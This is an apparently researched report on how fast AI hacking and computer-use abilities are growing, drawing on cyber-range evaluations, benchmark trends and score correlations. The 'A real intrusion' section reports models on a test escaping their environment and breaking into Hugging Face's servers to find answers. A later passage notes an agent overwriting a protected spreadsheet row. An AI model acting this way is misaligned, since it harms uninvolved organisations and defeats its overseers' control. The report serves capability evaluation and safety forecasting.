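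Irregular also gave both models 22 shorter tasks, each testing one skill. Average success rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In evasion, or avoiding detection, it rose only from 51% to 52%.

Evasion improved least, even though it had the most room for improvement. One would expect this if models practise mainly on tasks that don't penalise noisy attempts. But there were only 22 tasks across three skills, so the result could reflect the particular evasion problems Irregular chose.

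### Crossing a network

Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. These faults also limit coding agents on long programming jobs, so developers had a strong reason to fix them.

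In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a long simulated attack. The test used The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI built to simulate a small company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, averaging 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when the budget ran out.

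In the same evaluation, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. Solving single puzzles was clearly easier than carrying out dozens of steps in sequence.

The Last Ones was an easy target because AISI had deliberately left a route through the network, there were no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by July, both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over AISI's simulated company network.

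AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate account systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the computers run security software. This time AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

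Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any account. Its only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any of its runs.

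GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press coverage compared that run with the five months AISI had needed to build the network. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that building a network and breaking into one are different tasks. Nobody has published how long human attackers would take.

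The models got in by forming hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designing experiments to test them, and writing or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Engineers do much the same when they work with a badly documented system, as do AI researchers when they investigate why a training run failed. The behaviour appeared in models that are also among the best at coding, as we would expect if it shared a common cause with coding skill. This doesn't prove a common cause, because the two Astra models are better than GPT-5.6 Sol at many things.

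Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results from the versions on sale. The security software ran automatically, with no person or AI watching for intruders or responding to alerts. AISI had also turned off one of the main Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real employees. Its size had mixed effects, since a larger network offers more ways in but takes longer to explore.

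AISI also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as an intruder who already has a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that they can extend an intrusion but much weaker evidence that they can begin one. The next version of the range will test the two separately. The foothold alone can't explain why the Astra models succeeded, because the mistake was in the range itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage.

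Other conditions, including the lack of internet access and human help, held the models back, and AISI thinks that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, so its failures don't prove that it lacks the ability. Even so, AISI regards the results as a rapid advance since April. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer.

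GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened network but solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. These results are compatible because a network that is well protected by ordinary standards can still have weaknesses in how its many parts fit together, while a single product with excellent defences gives an attacker far fewer places to look. Most organisations have networks of ordinary products, and many of these networks are less well protected than Zero Energy.

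### An ordinary coding agent against the same challenges

Mythos Preview went only to selected defenders, and AISI tested the Astra models without their safeguards. Two studies from RAND, a nonprofit research institute, better reflect what an ordinary customer could do. They also show what changed when a coding agent replaced a chatbot.

AISI commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical skills. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. They had eight hours to attempt three chains of challenges, which covered attacking networks, attacking operating systems, and finding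 and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The chatbots helped little. The difference between people with and without AI was generally too small to rule out chance, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so the chatbots may have helped mainly by giving them basic knowledge and the motivation to continue. Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused had to ask at least three more times.

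In April 2026 the same institute repeated the challenges with Claude Code in place of the human participants. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, ran the agent with two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

To avoid supplying the expertise themselves, the researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process had frozen. Nobody had adapted Claude Code for hacking. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install it could now carry out attacks that people with some security training had failed to complete a few months earlier.

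The comparison mixes two changes, because the switch from chatbot to agent came with newer models. A person with a chatbot has to type in each suggestion, interpret the result and describe it back to the chatbot, and a novice can make a mistake at each step. An agent runs the command and reads the output itself. Running the 2025 models inside Claude Code, or giving people the 2026 models as chatbots, would show how much each change contributed.

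In at least one of the agent's results, the model came across progress that a different model had already made on the target and built on it, which saved time and money. Outside a test, this could make a badly cleaned-up break-in more dangerous, because the next agent could start where the last one stopped.

The challenges had no defenders to notice an attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues therefore think that capture-the-flag tasks are near the end of their usefulness and that future tests need active opponents. Such tests would also show how much AI helps the defence.

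Opus 4.6 helped to solve all of RAND's challenges, but it succeeded on only 15 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and got halfway through The Last Ones on average. In the spring of 2026, a coding agent on general sale had enough hacking skill to beat training exercises that most people could not finish, but not yet enough to write exploits for well-defended software or to take over a network reliably.

### A real intrusion

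In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. OpenAI had reduced the refusals of both models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, so that it could measure their full hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which attributes the intrusion mainly to the internal model. Because OpenAI had given the models a hacking task and loosened their safeguards, the intrusion is better evidence of what they can do than of how they would behave in ordinary use. Epoch AI argued that the ability should have surprised nobody, given models' scores on tests like those above. However, Hugging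 Face's defenders shut the models out after two days, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

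## Whether coding scores predict hacking scores

If skill at coding brings skill at hacking with it, a model's coding scores should predict fairly well how good it is at hacking. Researchers have measured both skills in enough models to start checking this. The two rise together at similar speeds, but that alone does not show that coding has any special connection with hacking.

### Estimating a time horizon

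METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts the same task six times. METR plots the model's success against the human times and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards 0% for very long ones.

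Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a human t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. For example, a model with an α of 3.6 and a β of 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The curve predicts these success rates for it:

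| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 86% |
| 32 minutes | 65% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 35% |
| 512 minutes | 14% |

The same model's 80% horizon is only 13 minutes. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends at both levels.

The curve averages over tasks that differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

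### Doubling times for hacking and software

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the same method to hacking, using a set of self-contained challenges in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the challenges and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and measured the 80% horizon. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

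AISI calculated from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks doubles every 4.2 months, also at 80% success and over roughly the same period. At these rates, the hacking horizon grows about sixfold in a year and the software horizon about sevenfold.

That difference is too small to mean much. Leaving any one model out of AISI's data moves the hacking figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. An independent reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, puts the software figure at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

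Other estimates for hacking vary more. Peters (2025) combined five existing tests in June 2025 and found a doubling time of about 5 months. Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's own estimate was 8 months in November 2025, before a few new models cut it by about 40%.

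| Estimate | Skill | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | 50% | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | 80% | 4.2 months |

The two studies' horizons are much less comparable than their doubling times. Peters put the best models of June 2025 at 6 minutes, and Lyptus put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about three hours. That is a thirtyfold rise, or nearly five doublings, in eight months. At either study's own rate, a rise that large should have taken about two years or more, so most of the difference must come from the tests and how the studies ran them.

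Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because many errors affect every model alike. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon will be too, but the doubling time will not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and distort the trend.

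Some errors do affect recent models more than old ones. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated 50% horizons more for recent models than for older ones. The correction lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR noted that curve-fitting choices matter more as models approach the maximum score.

Both sets of tasks have become too easy to show how fast these skills have grown since the spring. AISI's set includes only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI reported that both models were well above its February trend but could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or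 longer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills used in AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Why similar growth rates prove little

If two quantities both grow exponentially, each predicts the other almost perfectly. The software horizon doubles every 4.2 months and the hacking horizon every 4.7 months, so each doubling of the software horizon comes with a rise of about 86% in the hacking horizon. Plotted against each other on logarithmic scales, the two would form a nearly straight line even if the skills had nothing in common except that companies were spending more on both.

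The similar growth rates are limited evidence that coding practice improves hacking, because METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields too, although models' horizons in those fields are much longer or shorter. We would therefore expect a similar doubling time for hacking even if coding practice did not specifically improve it.

The two measurements also overlap because METR's "software" tasks include some cybersecurity tasks. A model that improved only at hacking would therefore raise its software horizon a little.

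Equal doubling times also don't guarantee equal growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and compared this with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If difficulty is flat over a different range for hacking tasks, models could double their horizons at the same rate in both fields while their underlying skill grew at different rates.

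A better check is to remove the trend over time. If coding skill produces hacking skill, a model that is unusually good at coding for its release date should also be unusually good at hacking for that date. A model that is just better in general will be ahead at everything.

### How far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was

Measuring a model's distance from the trend requires a scale that combines many tests, most of which have no human times. A capability index provides one. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

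p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One unit of extra ability raises this to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the actual scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they take overlap enough to link them. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the drawback of combining so many tests is that the units have no obvious meaning, unlike hours of human work.

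The formula also shows why easy tests hide large differences. Two models with abilities of 5 and 7 would score 99.3% and 99.9% on a test of difficulty 0, but 27% and 73% on a test of difficulty 6. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, since both were near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them.

Epoch AI publishes a general index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For its review of Mythos Preview, it built a version called the Cyber-ECI from about 15 cybersecurity tests and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from tests of building exploits and attacking whole networks. Its figures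 are for the version that Anthropic gave to defenders in April, and an earlier version was about level with GPT-5.5.

Interpreting the lead requires knowing where the same models stood on the general index. If Mythos Preview was also 7 months ahead there, its hacking ability would be expected of such a capable model. If it was on the general trend, something specific to hacking or coding must have improved. Epoch AI's review does not make this comparison, but a rough version is possible for Anthropic's models.

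METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) found that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was before, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If the faster rate began at once, Anthropic made as much progress in the six months to April 2026 as it would have made in a year at the old rate. That would have put Mythos Preview about 6 months ahead of the old general trend, close to its 7-month lead in hacking.

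This calculation leaves plenty of room for a lead specific to hacking. METR's range for the increase in speed is 1.3 to 3 times, which implies a general lead of 2 to 12 months. The two trend lines also cover different periods, and progress may not have been smooth. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and thought it fitted a jump with the Mythos models followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't include a similar comparison for GPT-5.5.

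METR's results on software tasks give some support to the idea that Mythos Preview's lead was larger in hacking than in coding. Adding the model to METR's software trend shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, whereas the model was far above AISI's trend for hacking. But METR tested an early version, and it added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day as the result, so a large lead in coding might not have shown up.

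### Seven models on the same tests

Comparing models with one another avoids some of the problems with trends. In December 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking that included scores for seven models on the same tests. SWE-Bench Verified is a coding test in which models try to fix reported problems in real software. In CVE-Bench they try to exploit known flaws in web applications, and in Cybench they attempt capture-the-flag tasks. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge. The table shows each score as a percentage, with the model's rank in brackets. Tied models share the average of their ranks.

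| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | CVE-Bench | Cybench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 (1) | 66.7 (1) | 46.9 (3) | 90.2 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 63.0 (2) | 65.6 (2) | 73.5 (1) | 89.8 (2) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2 (3) | 50.5 (3) | 40.0 (4.5) | 89.3 (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.8 (4) | 36.7 (5) | 40.0 (4.5) | 89.0 (4.5) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 44.6 (5) | 36.0 (6) | 35.5 (6) | 89.0 (4.5) |
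| gpt-oss | 42.6 (6) | 42.2 (4) | 49.5 (2) | 85.5 (7) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.4 (7) | 26.7 (7) | 16.7 (7) | 87.5 (6) |

A rank correlation measures how similar the order of the models is on two tests. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Between SWE-Bench Verified and CVE-Bench, gpt-oss's rank differs by two places and the ranks of two DeepSeek models differ by one place each, so D is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. With seven models, the correlation is 1 − 36/336, or 0.89.

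Other correlations weaken the evidence that coding scores predict hacking scores. SWE-Bench Verified has a correlation of only 0.56 with Cybench, the other hacking test. MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test that involves no coding or hacking, has a correlation of 0.77 with CVE-Bench. SWE-Bench Verified also correlates more strongly with MMLU-Pro (0.95) than with either hacking test.

One explanation is a general factor that makes some models better at everything because of their size, training or release date. A general factor alone can produce high correlations between particular skills. If coding has a correlation of 0.95 with general ability and hacking has a correlation of 0.9, we would expect a correlation of about 0.86 between coding and hacking (0.95 × 0.9), even if neither skill improved the other.

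CAISI's other tests complicate this explanation. Here is how well each of the non-hacking tests predicts the order of the models on the two hacking tests:

| Test | Subject | Correlation with CVE-Bench | Correlation with Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Coding | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, in several languages | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 0.36 | 0.45 |
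| GPQA | Science | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Coding scores are the best predictor of both. A single general factor would not easily explain why science and mathematics scores are so much worse as predictors. Much of the difference comes from Claude Opus 4, which ranks first in coding and on CVE-Bench but fifth in science and sixth on both mathematics tests.

This could mean that coding and hacking share skills that science questions don't need. It could also reflect the form of the tests, since the coding and hacking tests require a model to use tools over many steps, while the others require it to answer questions. A model that is good at long tasks would do well on the coding and hacking tests even if it had no special understanding of programs.

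Statisticians can try to remove the effect of general ability with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would agree among models that were equal on a third. With MMLU-Pro as the measure of general ability, the partial correlation between SWE-Bench Verified and CVE-Bench is 0.82, which suggests a strong link. Without DeepSeek R1, the weakest of the seven models, it drops to 0.29. Without gpt-oss instead, it rises to 1, because the coding and CVE-Bench rankings of the remaining six are identical. MMLU-Pro ranks those six in the same order, except that it ties two of the DeepSeek models, so the correlation of 1 depends entirely on that tie. The result is this unstable because the coding and knowledge tests rank the models almost identically, so little difference in coding remains once knowledge is held constant.

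Even the simple correlations are very uncertain with seven models. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.89 and from about −0.3 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.56. These intervals assume the models are independent, but three are DeepSeek's and presumably share a good deal of training. MMLU-Pro is also a poor measure of general ability here because all seven scores are within five points of one another.

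A single coding test is also a weak measure of coding skill. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that SWE-Bench covers only one kind of job, resolving reported issues, and that developers who train a model for a test may raise its score without making it much better at programming in general. That would weaken the correlation between coding scores and hacking scores even if coding skill carried over completely to hacking.

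All seven models also date from 2025, and the two hacking tests cover only puzzles and flaws in web applications. The correlations provide little evidence about harder exploits or attacks on whole networks.

For some forecasts, it hardly matters why coding and hacking scores are correlated. If a general factor drives both skills, an AI that is superhuman at research will probably still be a very good hacker, because it will be very capable overall. But a general factor would also raise other abilities, including ones unrelated to software. If the link is instead specific to coding, hacking should improve whenever developers train a model for coding, even if the model gets no better at anything else.

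### A test that could separate the explanations

Some existing comparisons hold general ability roughly constant. Meta's coding model was no better than its peers at writing exploits, but all the models failed almost every task, so the test was unlikely to reveal an advantage. Meta says safety training may also have affected the results, and it plans to test versions trained to attack. Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but this could reflect either coding skill or general ability, because the two models are similar in both.

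The cleanest test would be for a developer to give copies of one model equal amounts of extra practice at different skills. Some would practise coding, some mathematics, and the rest long tasks that require tools but no programming, such as planning a trip or preparing accounts. None would practise attacks. If only the coding copies became better at hacking, coding itself would be responsible. If the copies that practised long tasks improved as much as the coding copies, the useful skill would be persistence with tools. If all the copies improved equally, it would be something more general.

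The copies would have to run without safeguards and start with the same knowledge of security and the same token budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that progress through simulated attacks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used, with no sign of levelling off. A model with ten times the budget could easily look like a better hacker.

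The hacking tests should score each stage of an attack separately, because coding practice may help with some stages much more than others. They should also include security tasks of different lengths. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps on the simulated company network and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Comparing short security tasks with tasks of the same length in other fields would help distinguish these explanations.

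Researchers without access to a company's training could compare existing models instead, but they would need far more than seven. They would need about 30 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for one of 0.3. They would also have to remove the cybersecurity problems from METR's software tasks, and remove NL2Bash from the Cyber-ECI because it only tests whether models can turn plain instructions into computer commands. The measure of general ability would have to exclude both coding and hacking, because controlling for it would otherwise remove part of the link they were trying to find.

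## Autonomous computer operation

Computer use is the ability to operate ordinary software, either by typing instructions into a command line and reading the text that comes back, or by looking at a screen and clicking. Without it, an AI needs a person to carry out its suggestions. Coding practice prepares a model well for the command line, where most coding and hacking tests run, but it is much less obvious whether it also prepares a model for the graphical programs used in most office work.

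### Command line and screen

At a command line, every action is text or code. An agent can rename a thousand files with a two-line program, and if the program fails, an error message usually gives the reason in text. Coding agents work this way all the time, so this half of computer use is barely a separate ability from coding.

An agent that works through the screen gets a picture and has to find the right control, work out what the control does and choose a point to click. Some models write their mouse movements as code, but the code is trivial and the hard part is knowing where to click. The agent also has to click before the screen changes. In one task from *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, a pop-up drifts across a hotel-booking page. Agents saw its close button but clicked where the button had been, because the pop-up moved while they were deciding what to do.

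*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use the screen with agents that use the command line on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. However, the command-line agents were restricted to a fixed set of commands for each application and could not write their own programs. Those commands could meet only 37.6% of the conditions that the graders checked. The researchers then used the graders to find out what was missing and filled the gaps, which raised the command-line score to 69.3%. Because the graders guided the additions, this score is closer to an upper limit than to a normal result, but it suggests that the tools limited the agent more than its skill did.

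The command line is also faster. On 343 tasks suited to both the screen and the command line, *OpenComputer* (2026) found that screen agents passed more often but took two to four times as long as Claude Code, which averaged 141 seconds.

*Learn from Move* (2026) cites two projects in which agents did better by combining the screen with programming tools, and questions how much longer screen tests should get when another interface can make the work much simpler. A test that forbids other interfaces measures screen skill well, but it may understate what an agent could do if allowed to use them.

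### Moving a company's records

By either route, the agent repeats a loop: it observes the computer's state, chooses an action, acts, checks the result and recovers if something went wrong. Suppose a company wants an agent to move its customer records from an old sales system to a new one. Each stage of the loop mixes programming with other work:

| Stage | Programming | Other work |
|---|---|---|
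| Observe | Export the records and list their fields | Find the export button, and learn what staff meant by a code such as "H" |
| Choose | Plan how to convert each field | Decide which of two conflicting addresses is right, or ask someone who knows |
| Act | Convert the dates, remove duplicates and load the records | Click through the import screens if the new system offers no other way in |
| Check | Compare counts and totals in the two systems | Decide which differences matter to the business |
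| Recover | Restore the backup, correct the program and run it again | Deal with customers whom the new system has already emailed |

If a task involves two systems that both accept commands, an agent that programs well can do most of the work. The remaining work is small, but mistakes in it can ruin the result. For example, if the agent guesses that "H" means "high priority" when it means "on hold", its program will repeat the mistake thousands of times without producing an error message.

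In a purchase-order task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agent has to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet while colleagues send messages that change the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one of the approvals. Across all tasks, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and similar routes, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those routes and the screen. Programming skill can lead a model to write code even when the information it needs is on the screen.

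### What the benchmarks measure

The original *OSWorld* test, from 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary software, and a script checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. According to the paper's abstract, people could complete about 72% of the tasks and the best model at the time about 12%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and the best agent system had scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

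Models have therefore passed the human baseline, but only on tasks that take people about two minutes each. The comparison is also rough. Epoch AI points out that the test's instructions keep changing, and that about 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, so a model passes them by saying so. The grading script ignores how the agent reached the final state, so a model loses no points for doing something its user would never have allowed.

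OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent claims travel expenses. It reads the company's rules, gathers receipts from an email account and charges from a bank account, finds an employee's details in an old report, and reacts to an email that arrives halfway through. If the evidence conflicts, it should ask the user, who is played by another model. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and full completion means passing all of them. Two people worked through every task to check that it was possible, but OSWorld 2.0 reports how long people take, not how often they succeed.

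Claude Opus 4.8 did best in June, completing 20.6% of the tasks, with an average partial score of 54.8%. Results since then are higher but hard to compare, because the tasks and grading have changed. Steel.dev, which compiles the scores, lists 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 in a run by Snorkel AI, which co-authored the benchmark. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 after modifying some of the tasks and the grading.

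Speed has improved as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a partial score of 72.6% on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes to reach 65.7%.

### Good coders that are weaker at the screen

If coding practice produced skill at computer use, models should rank similarly on the two. A table that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 in November allows a small check of this. FrontierCode and FrontierSWE test coding, AutomationBench tests business workflows, and OSWorld 2.1 is an update of OSWorld 2.0. All figures are percentages, and the OSWorld figures are partial scores.

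| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 | OSWorld 2.1 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1 | 69.9 | 89.3 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 62.3 | 87.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 65.5 | 79.5 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 53.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4 | 56.3 | 83.5 | 31.4 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks second on FrontierSWE but last on OSWorld. Fable 5.1 ranks last on both coding tests but above two other models on OSWorld. The two coding tests have a rank correlation of 0.9 with each other, but only 0.6 and 0.3 with OSWorld.

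Five models are too few to support a firm conclusion. Three of them are Anthropic's, and Anthropic also published the table, so Claude's lead on OSWorld may partly reflect how the company ran the test. Some of the five are better at computer use than others, but none is weak at it, so the table has no example of an excellent programmer that can't use a computer.

Two models from the spring show a larger difference. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (R&D World, 2026). On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%. Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as many tokens per task, so its advantage may have come partly from effort. But GPT-5.5 did not improve when the testers raised its limit from 150 steps to 500.

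From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, performance at operating software improved greatly, while performance on one kind of programming barely changed. OpenAI reports that scores rose from 76.9% to 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item in a screenshot, and from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The score on the coding test DeepSWE rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%. However, the Terminal-Bench 4.0 score rose by about 20 points, so some coding skills also improved.

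OpenAI attributes part of the progress to targeted training for professional environments. Command-line operation comes with coding skill, but skilled screen operation mostly doesn't. Developers train models to use screens because customers will pay for it. This difference has little effect on the timing, since both skills have arrived before superhuman research skill.

### Hours without supervision

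Errors accumulate over a long office task as they do over a long exploit. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only a quarter of its tasks. In practice, errors cluster, because an agent that misunderstands a task fails many checkpoints, while one that understands it may pass them all. This clustering explains how Opus 4.8 could complete a fifth of the tasks with a partial score of only 55%.

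In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared by task length completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes most failures to lost instructions, missed messages, guesses where the agent should have asked, and skipped checks. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from or repairing mistakes.

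Even among tasks that people finish in under half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents, often because the tasks required quick reactions or judging an image. The link between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds is therefore weaker here than the one METR found in software tasks.

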